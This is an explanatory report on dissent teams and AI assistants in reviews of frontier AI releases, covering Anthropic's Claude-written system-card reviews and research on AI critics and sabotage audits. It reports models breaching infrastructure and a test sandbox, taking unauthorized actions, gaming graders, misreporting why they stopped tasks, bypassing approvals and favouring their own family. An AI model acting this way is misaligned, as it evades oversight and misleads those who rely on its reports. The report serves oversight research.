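# Combining human dissenters and AI assistants in reviews of frontier AI training and deployment

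## What does a dissent team do before an AI model is trained or released?

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), train the most capable AI models. Before a developer trains or deploys a new model, a person or body called the approver has to accept the risks. A dissent team is a group of people, with or without AI assistants, assigned to argue that the training or release should not go ahead. The team raises objections, which are specific reasons why the evidence does not support approval. The approver can question the human dissenters and hold them responsible for their objections. The AI assistants are language models, often running as agents with access to files and tools.

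### Training approvals and deployment approvals

When an approver decides on training, the model does not yet exist, so the evidence consists of forecasts, tests of earlier models, and descriptions of the data, the computers and the restrictions around the training run. Objections at this stage therefore mostly concern containment, including whether a half-trained model could get out of its test environment and whether anyone would notice. By deployment, the model exists and dissenters can cite its behavior in tests.

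Models can do damage before they are released to customers. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after several of its models breached the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of which involved unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a British government cybersecurity test (Fortune, 2026). On November 30, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). An approver has options besides approving or rejecting a model. Both companies have released models to selected partners first or slowed a release down (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized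 actions*, 2026).

A company can also deploy a model only for internal use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to sell. Staff reviewed it before internal use, but the review was much shorter than one for a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. The blogger thezvi adds in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, that the evidence in such reviews comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints (versions of the model saved earlier in training). A dissent team that started its review only at public release would miss the decision to use a model internally.

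### What the approvers read

Approvers usually read test results and two kinds of document based on them, rather than the raw material. A system card is a developer's published account of one model's capabilities and safety tests. For example, the Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests related to chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, which roughly means a model acting against what its developer intended. A risk report is a written argument about how much catastrophic risk the developer's models pose. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones, and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

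A dissenter can look for the claims that the rest of an argument depends on. The misalignment chapter in the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without being detected. As thezvi points out, Anthropic concedes that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too, so someone arguing against approval would start with Claim 1.

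Both documents are based on primary evidence: transcripts of what the models wrote and did, individual test results, code and logs. AI models now do much of the reading of this evidence. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one example. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons help did not run on conversations between its models and outside contractors. To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message and flag the dangerous ones. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

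People read 92 transcripts out of some 133 million exchanges. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends on what Sonnet 5 failed to flag, and the human reading, as reported, did not sample the unflagged conversations.

Anthropic's routine monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude works similarly. AI monitors scan the traffic, other AI stages discard likely false alarms and summarize the rest, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. An approver who reads one reassuring sentence in a risk report may therefore be relying on evidence about a model's behavior that AI has filtered several times.

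### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, the company's experts draft the risk report and then collect internal feedback on its weaknesses and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, receive both the draft and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the training and deployment plans that depend on it. The decision and the feedback then go to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers create anyway.

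Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusion. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review, though by mid-August it had not requested one of the August report. Reviewers get 30 days, which can start after the two executives have approved, so a good objection may arrive too late to affect the decision. Anthropic has written that it will try to move the review earlier.

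It is unclear whether the compulsory review rule now applies. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In a system card the day before, it had judged that its newest released model had not. Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the announcement concerns the company's pace of research and the system card concerns a single model. The rule, however, depends on whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. METR, an independent evaluator, has already reviewed parts of two of the risk reports and found that the February one did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has also begun working with outside evaluators who sit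 inside the company and have access like an employee's.

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a Board committee oversees the result. According to OpenAI's summary of the framework, the group can recommend anything from approving a deployment to requiring more tests or stronger protections. A model that reaches the "High" capability level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the details may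 change.

Dissenters at Anthropic have to rely more on persuasion than they once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first scaling policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. A dissenter could then point to a missing safeguard and the commitment to pause. Since the policy was rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic has kept firm promises to delay only for certain competitive situations. It says it otherwise remains free to pause when it sees fit, so a dissenter now has to win an argument about whether the risk is acceptable.

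### Devil's advocates and authentic dissent

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to oppose a proposal whatever they believe. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which appointed an official to argue against candidates for sainthood. Authentic dissent comes from someone who really disagrees. In the summer of 2026, for example, senior people at Anthropic disagreed over whether to raise the company's misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low".

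Assigning the dissent role is useful even if people disagree anyway, partly because silence is hard to interpret. If nobody objects to a release, the approver cannot tell whether the evidence is sound, nobody looked, or somebody looked and kept quiet. An assignment at least guarantees that someone looked. Another reason is that everyone involved is under pressure to ship. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can run against "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and thezvi warns readers to expect rationalizations when a company is rushing towards a release.

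Ordinary feedback can also improve the risk report without changing the decision. Anthropic collects criticism of the report and may use it to revise the text, so a critic who finds a hole in the reasoning can end up improving a paragraph while the model is released unchanged. A dissent team challenges the decision itself. The obvious weakness of an assigned opponent is that the approver knows the opponent may not believe the objections.

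### The four tasks, in one example

The work of a dissent team divides into raising, selecting, checking and pressing objections. An invented case shows how they differ.

Suppose a draft system card contains the claim that a new model "does not hide its mistakes". The evidence is a test of 500 coding jobs. After each job, the model wrote a closing message to the user. An AI grader checked the 500 messages for false statements and found two.

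*Raising* means coming up with possible reasons for doubt. A human dissenter notices that the grader saw only the closing messages, so it could not detect what had gone wrong during the job. The team has an AI assistant compare all 500 messages with the logs. It returns 40 jobs in which the log shows a failure that the message leaves out, along with a dozen other complaints about sample size, wording and the choice of tasks.

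*Selecting* means deciding which of these objections deserve the approver's time. The team drops the complaints about wording and holds back the one about sample size, which is fair but would not change anyone's mind. It keeps the point about the grader because the claim fails if that point is right.

*Checking* means testing the objection against the primary evidence. A dissenter reads the 40 logs that the assistant flagged. In 29 of them, the model had fixed the failure before finishing, so there was no remaining failure to report. In the other 11, the failure was still there when the model told the user that the work was complete. The dissenter also reads 30 jobs that the assistant did not flag, in case it missed a pattern, and finds nothing new. The objection still holds, but for fewer jobs than the assistant flagged. The problem occurred in at least 11 of 500 jobs, or about 2%, while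 the draft counted only two jobs.

*Pressing* means putting the objection to the approver and persisting until the approver answers it. In this example, the approver replies that 2% is not much and offers to change the sentence to "rarely hides its mistakes". The dissenter rejects this because the risk report relies on the same claim to argue that staff would notice if the model sabotaged their work, and a softer adverb does not fix that argument. The approver then postpones the release until the testers have rerun the jobs with a grader that sees the full logs. Releasing the model anyway and recording why would also have counted as an answer. To get an answer, the dissenter needs standing: the right to raise the matter, access to the approver, and enough credibility that the approver cannot simply dismiss the objection.

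### Why AI assistants are attractive, and awkward

The most obvious reason to use AI is the amount of material to review. The August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, and the material behind it is far more than any team of people could read. Speed also matters, especially in the short reviews before internal use. Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal messages, documents and code criticize a draft of that report, which took 24 minutes, while an outside reviewer gets 30 days.

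An AI assistant also has no career to protect. An employee who argues against a release is opposing colleagues' work, possibly a manager's, and may be putting the value of their own shares at risk. The assistant's lack of such stakes is an advantage, but it is still far from independent, because the developer chooses which version to use, writes its instructions, decides which files it can open, and may also have trained it. Anthropic bars outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. It has set no equivalent test for an AI reviewer, and a Claude model assessing other Claude models would have trouble passing one. The Claude-written review of the August report opens by acknowledging this conflict of interest.

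The deeper worry is that the reviewer and the system under review may share a blind spot. Two models with similar training may both treat the same bad habit as normal. In the invented case above, an assistant inclined to trust a confident closing message would have agreed with the grader, and the 11 bad jobs would have stayed in the logs. An AI system could also deceive reviewers deliberately. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI heavily automates research, AI systems may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, so assessors should consider carefully whether those systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic now expects its models to reach that stage.

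No developer is known to have published a program that gives one mandated team all four tasks. The nearest precedent is a pilot from the summer of 2025, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and published it with critiques from its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR. No decision depended on the outcome, because Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 fell below the threshold at which its policy required such a report. Pressing has the least support of the four tasks. Under the July 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must receive the internal criticism and pass it on to the Board and the Trust, but they need not answer it.

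## What happened when an AI model reviewed its developer's safety assessment?

Anthropic has had a Claude model criticize at least six of its 2026 system cards before publication, and it prints the model's opinion in each card. The reviews cover only the cards' alignment sections. One example is the review in the card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on May 28.

### The review of the Opus 4.8 card

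The reviewer was Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. Anthropic gave it a near-final draft of the alignment section, which runs to 73 pages in the published card. Mythos Preview could also search many of the company's internal Slack channels, including most of the staff discussion of the assessment, and could delegate parts of the job to other AI agents, called subagents.

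Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to compare the draft with "the state of internal discussions" and say whether it misrepresented anything material, left out important concerns, or fell short in some other important way. It wanted high-level points, not typo corrections. It explained that it wanted to be as transparent as possible without publishing competitively sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or making claims it could not stand behind. It also asked for a short summary of Mythos Preview's opinion that it could publish under the same constraints.

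Mythos Preview judged the draft broadly accurate and candid. It reported finding no false statements and no evidence that anyone had omitted anything in bad faith. It also named three gaps.

The most serious one concerned grading. During training, a program or another model scores the new model's answers, and Opus 4.8 increasingly reasoned about how its answers would be scored. Anthropic called this the most concerning trend in the model's training because it may mean that Opus 4.8 puts looking successful ahead of being successful. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model considered in its written reasoning how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Researchers who examined its internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of the episodes they sampled, including some in which it never mentioned grading in its written reasoning.

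The draft reassured readers that none of this had made the model's outward behavior worse. Mythos Preview objected that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, in which a model behaves in whatever way it expects training to reward. The reassurance therefore relied on tests designed to detect other problems.

The second gap concerned a pattern in which Opus 4.8 sometimes quit a task before finishing and presented this as a principled limitation. Staff had discussed the pattern prominently, and researchers had reported evidence from the model's internals that it was aware of taking a shortcut. The draft covered users' complaints and the internal evidence separately, which made each seem minor, but together they suggest that the model was giving a false reason for stopping.

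The last gap concerned a claim about transcripts from late in training. Mythos Preview recommended that the authors confirm someone had checked the version of the model being shipped, across the relevant types of training environment.

In a one-sentence public reply, Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and agreed that it would ideally report better measurements of training-gaming, but it published the card without them. The reply did not mention the other two points. The published card still lists early stopping among pilot users' complaints, alongside the model's habit of telling people to go to bed, and does not direct the reader there to the evidence from the model's internals.

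### Anchoring on an earlier review

Along with the prompt, Anthropic sent Mythos Preview a note asking it not to read discussion of earlier reviews or let it influence its own review. The note also listed places where the model might come across such discussion. Anthropic found that without the note, the model discovered information about its review of the previous card, for Opus 4.7, and produced a very similar review.

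Repeating the earlier review's points would have been a poor substitute for a new review. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of that card, lists three points from the earlier review: staff had put the assessment together under time pressure, some questions about evaluation awareness (a model recognizing that it is being tested) were still open, and the evidence from internal use was thinner than for some earlier models. Anthropic broadly agreed. These are fair points to raise with an approver, and the one about time pressure is arguably the most useful in any of the six reviews. But they would sound plausible about almost any system card, and none of them is among the three gaps in the Opus 4.8 draft. An approver who saw them twice might have taken the second review as confirmation of the first.

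The more of a company's records an assistant can search, the more likely it is to find an existing answer to the question it was asked. Human dissenters may also be tempted to reuse existing answers, and a team can reduce this by having them read separately before they confer. Anthropic's remedy is a note that works only if the model follows the request in it. Blocking access to the channels that contain old reviews would be safer. Still, Anthropic has kept the note for each later card reviewed here, and the later reviews raise different objections from one another.

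### The same exercise on other cards

Anthropic kept the practice through at least September 1, when it published the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. The prompt hardly changed, but since July the reviewer has been Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Model assessed (2026) | Reviewer | Access | Main objections | Visible response |
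|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | Draft and relevant Slack discussions | Time pressure; open questions about evaluation awareness; thin evidence from internal use | Broad agreement |
| Opus 4.8 (May 28) | Mythos Preview | Draft, many Slack channels, subagents | No test for training-gaming; early stopping weakly connected to internal evidence; unconfirmed claim about late training | Agreement that better measurements of training-gaming would be desirable |
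| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 9) | Mythos Preview | As for Opus 4.8 | Problems fixed during development not all described; some detail withheld as competitively sensitive; no reasons given for decisions that staff expected to worsen some behavior | Broad agreement, with a remark that the review was slightly too warm |
| Sonnet 5 (June 30) | Mythos Preview | As for Opus 4.8 | A pattern of taking shortcuts around approvals; more kinds of harm had worsened than the prose conveyed; one softened wording | No specific change named; the reviewer revised its own text |
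| Opus 5 (July 24) | Mythos 5 | As for Opus 4.8 | Nothing on how the model directs other agents; understated measurements of confident claims later retracted; inconsistencies | Unspecified revisions; plans for new tests |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1) | Mythos 5 | As for Opus 4.8 | Two related incidents not described individually; one borderline result left out; incomplete list of blind spots | A reply to each objection; no change announced |

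Almost all the objections are about omission or emphasis, as one would expect from comparing a draft with staff conversations. Some relied on information that no outside reader had. In July, for example, Mythos 5 judged that the draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Someone outside the company would not have known that these measurements existed. In the published card, Anthropic lists overconfident claims first among the themes in internal users' feedback, but gives no figure for them there.

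It is hard to tell what the reviews changed because the drafts are not public. The Opus 5 review ends with a statement that Anthropic made revisions, but the model wrote that statement, and Anthropic does not list the revisions.

Later cards give some hints about whether the reviews had any effect. In July, Mythos 5 recommended that Anthropic acknowledge how little its automated audit covered situations with several AI agents, and in September Anthropic acknowledged "relatively thin coverage" of them. The Mythos 5 card, published twelve days after the one for Opus 4.8, included research on two of the gaps raised in the Opus 4.8 review. Anthropic reported new measurements of grader awareness and its effects, and cases in which the model stopped early because of what its internals represented as fatigue or a shortage of tokens, but didn't give that reason. The reviews may have helped, but staff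 were already worried about both subjects and could well have started this work before Mythos Preview wrote anything.

Anthropic has come closest to answering objections properly in its September reply. It explained that it needed outside partners' permission to describe the two other incidents, and that it considered both milder than the one it had reported. It said it had left out the borderline result because the difference was within statistical noise. It wrote that the missing blind spots mainly involved behaviors too rare to characterize with any feasible number of tests, which is an inherent limitation of behavioral testing. This last answer is weak, because readers have more reason to want a limitation on the list if it is permanent. But since Anthropic gave its reasons, a dissenter can dispute them.

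### What was lost before publication

The published reviews are summaries, and at least two of them are milder than what the model first produced. Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a list of candidate concerns along with its review of the Mythos 5 card. Anthropic said the review was perhaps slightly warmer than the list seemed to merit, but published only the review.

Mythos Preview also made a basic mistake in that review by writing as though it were the model being assessed, referring to "my alignment properties" and to its own internal states. Anthropic noted the error in a caption. A human dissenter who didn't read such a report closely before taking it to an approver would have lost some credibility on the first page.

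The review of Sonnet 5's alignment section changed after Mythos Preview had what Anthropic describes as a brief conversation with a person about what the section was meant to cover. The model had originally criticized the section for leaving out two regressions in how Sonnet 5 follows messaging guidelines for suicidal users, a subject Anthropic has historically treated as outside its scope. It had also raised a concern that the section included too little about Sonnet 5 leaking confidential information unprompted, but after looking further, it concluded that such leaks were no more frequent overall than in earlier models.

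Both corrections may have been right, and Anthropic disclosed them. But an organization under review could also convince an assistant that a relevant objection does not belong, and the assistant could then withdraw it before anyone else sees it. A dissent team would want the original list of objections, with a note of what was dropped and why, because an objection that is out of scope for one chapter may still matter to the decision.

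### A fairness check is not a case against release

Anthropic asked Mythos Preview whether the text fairly summarized what Anthropic's staff knew. A text that candidly described inadequate evidence would still be a fair summary. For example, in its objection about training-gaming, Mythos Preview suggested that the draft "more clearly acknowledge" that no specific test existed. Anthropic could have satisfied that objection by adding one sentence, without creating a test. Someone arguing against release would have asked why the release should not wait for the test.

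None of the five reviews that Anthropic published from May to September recommends a delay, but nobody had asked for a recommendation. Anthropic describes the exercise as an experimental source of assurance that the assessment is accurate and complete, which is separate from the approver's decision. A dissent team would have to give the model a more hostile prompt, telling it to find the claim that the case for release most depends on, look for the best evidence against it, and explain what would have to be true for the release to be a mistake.

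Comparing a draft with staff discussion also cannot reveal what the staff have missed. In July, Anthropic rated catastrophic risk from misalignment "very low" in the Opus 5 card, and Mythos 5 found no misrepresentation in the claims it checked against internal findings. In September, Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, had caught several recent incidents, including the ones during cybersecurity tests. Uncertainty from these incidents led it to raise the rating to "low". The July card could have accurately reported what staff believed and still have been too optimistic.

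Staff discussion is mostly a secondary source. When Mythos Preview raised the early-stopping pattern, it referred to "reported" evidence, which suggests it was relying on what researchers had written about the model's internals. In September, Mythos 5 went further and spot-checked some of the card's numbers against the underlying data. They matched, including one comparison that staff had corrected after finding a bug in an evaluation. The published review does not specify how many numbers Mythos 5 checked or which ones.

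All five reviews from May to September are positive overall, which could mean that Anthropic writes honest drafts, that the reviewer is lenient, or both. A finding of "no false statements" would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had also planted some false statements in a draft and reported how many the model found.

The narrow scope of the reviews also matters. The executive summary of the June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 described the alignment risk as "low", but in the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as "very low". Mythos Preview had been given only the alignment section of the June card, so it could not question the wording of the summary, which is the part a busy approver is most likely to read.

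### Reviewers from the same family

Critics' deeper objection to the Opus 4.8 assessment is that Claude models did much of the evaluating. Opus 4.7 summarized Opus 4.8's training transcripts so that staff could screen them. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 with its safeguards removed were the two investigators in the automated audit. Opus 4.7 also scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Mythos Preview then reviewed the account of these evaluations. If these models share blind spots, they may agree with each other even where the assessment is wrong.

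Anthropic acknowledges that scores from Opus 4.7 may inherit that model's biases. It also tests for favoritism by checking whether a model grades a transcript more kindly when told that Claude wrote it. This test can detect bias that the label triggers, but not errors the grader would make regardless of the label, such as accepting a confident but unsupported explanation. Opus 4.7 also showed some favoritism on this test. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as the first model since Opus 4.7 to show slightly more lenience toward Claude's work.

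Opus 4.8 also had evaluators other than Claude models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Andon Labs, an outside testing company, examined it, though on a narrower range of scenarios. Anthropic also reports that its experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts themselves.

A model can notice that staff were worried about a problem the draft hardly mentions by comparing the two texts, even if it shares the reviewed model's ideas about good behavior. The reviewers have also raised points unflattering to Claude. During an outside test, Fable 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files it should not have been able to access. The testing partner then found that Fable 5 had done the same. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so Mythos 5 was reviewing a card that described its own weakness. Its review still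 criticized the card for not giving a separate account of two related incidents.

This is a good defense of the final review, but it does not help with the earlier stages. Suppose Opus 4.7 overlooks a bad pattern while summarizing training transcripts, and the pattern does not turn up in the sample that people read. Staff will not discuss it, and it will not appear in the draft. Mythos Preview can then correctly report that the draft matches the discussion. Experiments are needed to show how often related models miss the same things, but replacing only the final reviewer with another company's model would not solve this problem. The replacement would also have to read the transcripts. Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to send those, or its internal Slack messages, to a competitor. It could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but the second opinion would then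 come from a weaker model.

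## Which flaws do AI assistants find, and which do they miss?

An AI reviewer can overlook a real flaw or report one that does not exist. *Recall* is the share of real flaws that a reviewer finds, and *precision* is the share of reported flaws that are real. Suppose a draft risk report contains 10 flaws, and an assistant raises 12 objections, 6 of which identify different real flaws. Its recall is 60% (6 of 10) and its precision is 50% (6 of 12). The assistant might find the other 4 flaws if it raised 100 more objections, but someone would have to read them all.

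People measure precision by checking the flaws a reviewer reports. *To Err Is Human* (2025) checked 316 mistakes that an AI tool had flagged in 60 papers on AI and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Recall is harder to measure because there may be flaws that nobody has noticed, so researchers often plant errors, called seeded flaws, and count how many the reviewer finds. The same tool found 60% of 90 seeded mistakes. Anthropic gave neither figure with Claude's reviews of its system cards, so most of the evidence has to come from other kinds of document.

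### OpenAI's critique models

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, but people miss errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) therefore trained models to point out errors, using critiques that people had written of short summaries. For one test, people wrote summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw, and others looked for it. Those working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and those who also saw eight critiques from the model found it 45% of the time. The share of people's critiques that were valid hardly fell with the model's help, from 73% to 71%, which suggests that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, did not undo the gain.

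Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. The gap between the two abilities did not clearly close as models grew, which suggests that even the larger models left relevant knowledge out of their critiques. A misaligned reviewer could also withhold an objection on purpose.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had found it. OpenAI trained another model to predict their rankings and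 used its scores to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. But it also reported many more nonexistent bugs than people did and more often raised trivial complaints.

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. These teams wrote critiques about as thorough as CriticGPT's and much more thorough than those by people alone. They invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone but more than people alone. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they helped mainly by removing false objections.

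Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating many critiques and choosing how strongly to favor longer ones, but they did not know which setting was best for training. A dissent team has the same problem, because missing a serious flaw before a release could do great harm, but an approver who has heard several false alarms may not listen to the next objection.

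### Errors in research papers

Research papers resemble system cards more than short pieces of code do, because a reviewer has to compare claims with methods, tables and references over many pages. Early results were poor. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. The precision figure may be too low, because Son and colleagues counted every flag outside the 91 known errors as false, and the papers may contain other errors. The checkers in *To Err Is Human* confirmed more than four mistakes per paper.

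Newer models do much better on at least some of this material. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single pass. Google's tool found 89.7% with the same model by splitting each paper into segments, spending more computation on the difficult ones and merging the results. These numbers are not directly comparable with o3's because the grading was more lenient and Gemini may have seen some of the retractions in training. The difference between the two Gemini results is more informative because it shows how much performance depends on the way a team runs a model.

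In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) reported results by type of flaw. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, all newer than the models' training data, and tested twelve review systems. The table covers three of the strongest: GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions; Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same instructions; and Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which combines models from several developers. Each cell shows the share of errors found in astrophysics, then in machine learning.

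| Type of seeded flaw | GPT-5.5 | Claude Code | Skepthical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented citations | 18% / 58% | 27% / 60% | 47% / 53% |
| Wrong or inconsistent numbers | 80% / 91% | 91% / 87% | 80% / 91% |
| Mathematical errors | 76% / 91% | 71% / 71% | 74% / 78% |
| General issues, from typos to contradictions | 73% / 84% | 56% / 76% | 82% / 84% |

The assistants were weakest at checking citations. The models' training apparently covered the machine-learning literature well enough for them to notice many false citations from memory, but it covered astrophysics less well. Skepthical did better on astrophysics citations because it had to open the cited papers. Claude Code could have downloaded them too, but never did. A system card is closer to the astrophysics case, because it relies largely on internal tests that no model is likely to have seen in training. Giving an assistant access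 to the test results behind a claim may not be enough, so a dissent team should require it to open them.

Even when a model can read the source, it may accept evidence that is only on the same topic as the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations, including ones that named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage. On the hard examples from court opinions, recall ranged from 36.5% to 60.6%, and models often mistook overlap in topic for support. In a safety review, the equivalent mistake would be to accept a test of whether monitors notice sabotage as evidence that the model does not attempt sabotage.

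AI assistants have even more trouble noticing missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the plan made before a study) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system pointed out that some measures or exclusions might have gone unreported.

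In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On average, 92.3% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer were correct, compared with between 81.9% and 86.2% for the three AI models. However, the scientists rated the models' correct criticisms as more significant than the best human reviewer's. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human reviewer's. The models could submit at most five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit, which may have raised the models' averages.

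Most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from misunderstanding a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues. Mathematical objections need particularly careful checking. Zubeldia and colleagues judged that 30% of the leading systems' mathematical flags on unaltered astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues.

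An assistant's specific objections are also more useful than its overall verdict. The survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment on 133 accepted papers in which researchers made changes that undermined the papers' soundness. The automated reviewers' scores and tone did not differ significantly between these changes and superficial edits. A positive overall review therefore gives an approver little reassurance.

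### Safety arguments and hidden behavior

There is much less research on how well models criticize safety arguments. Engineers in some industries write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They call a reason to doubt one of the claims a defeater. *CoDefeater* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to suggest defeaters in two real-world case studies and presented its results as preliminary. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reported that earlier work on language-model systems for assurance had not tried to automate the review of a whole case. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) explores software that would sort valid defeaters from invalid ones. It cites an assessment that models' work on assurance cases is "relatively good", but not good enough to certify mission-critical systems without people.

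Researchers have done more to test whether AI agents can find bad behavior in other models. They train a model to have a hidden behavior and see whether an agent discovers it, which is similar to seeding a document with errors. In July 2025, Anthropic described three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 implanted behaviors. Another writes tests for suspected behaviors, and 88% of its tests measured what they were supposed to.

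*AuditBench* (2026) extended this to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Agents did best with tools that probed a model only through its inputs and outputs. Some tools produced accurate hypotheses that the agents failed to use well. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the test included only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

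*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the study closest to the work of a dissent team. A researcher ran ten AI safety experiments honestly and produced twelve further versions with deliberate flaws meant to change the main conclusion. Twenty-five people then audited the records. For each record, an auditor had 90 minutes of working time, two reviews by Claude Opus 4.8, access to other AI agents, and permission to rerun experiments. On average, the auditors fully identified 17% of the flaws they could have found. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone and unable to run experiments, fully identified 32%.

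The difference between people and models could still be due to chance, and since every person had AI help, the experiment does not show what the help added. People and models did find different flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that no person had found even in part. One of these was also in the Opus 4.8 reviews that the auditors had received, but no auditor reported it.

Shenoy and colleagues also show why precision, the share of flagged records that are actually flawed, depends on how common flaws are. About half of the records in their experiment contained sabotage. If only 1% did, and the auditors were equally accurate, about 1.6% of the records they flagged would be sabotaged. A dissent team that uses an assistant to scan thousands of mostly unsabotaged transcripts should expect far more false alarms than the assistant's accuracy on a balanced test suggests.

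### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first. To measure this, researchers have to allow for accuracy, because two good models will often agree simply by both being right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the agreement they would expect if the models' errors were unrelated. Their measure is:

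(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

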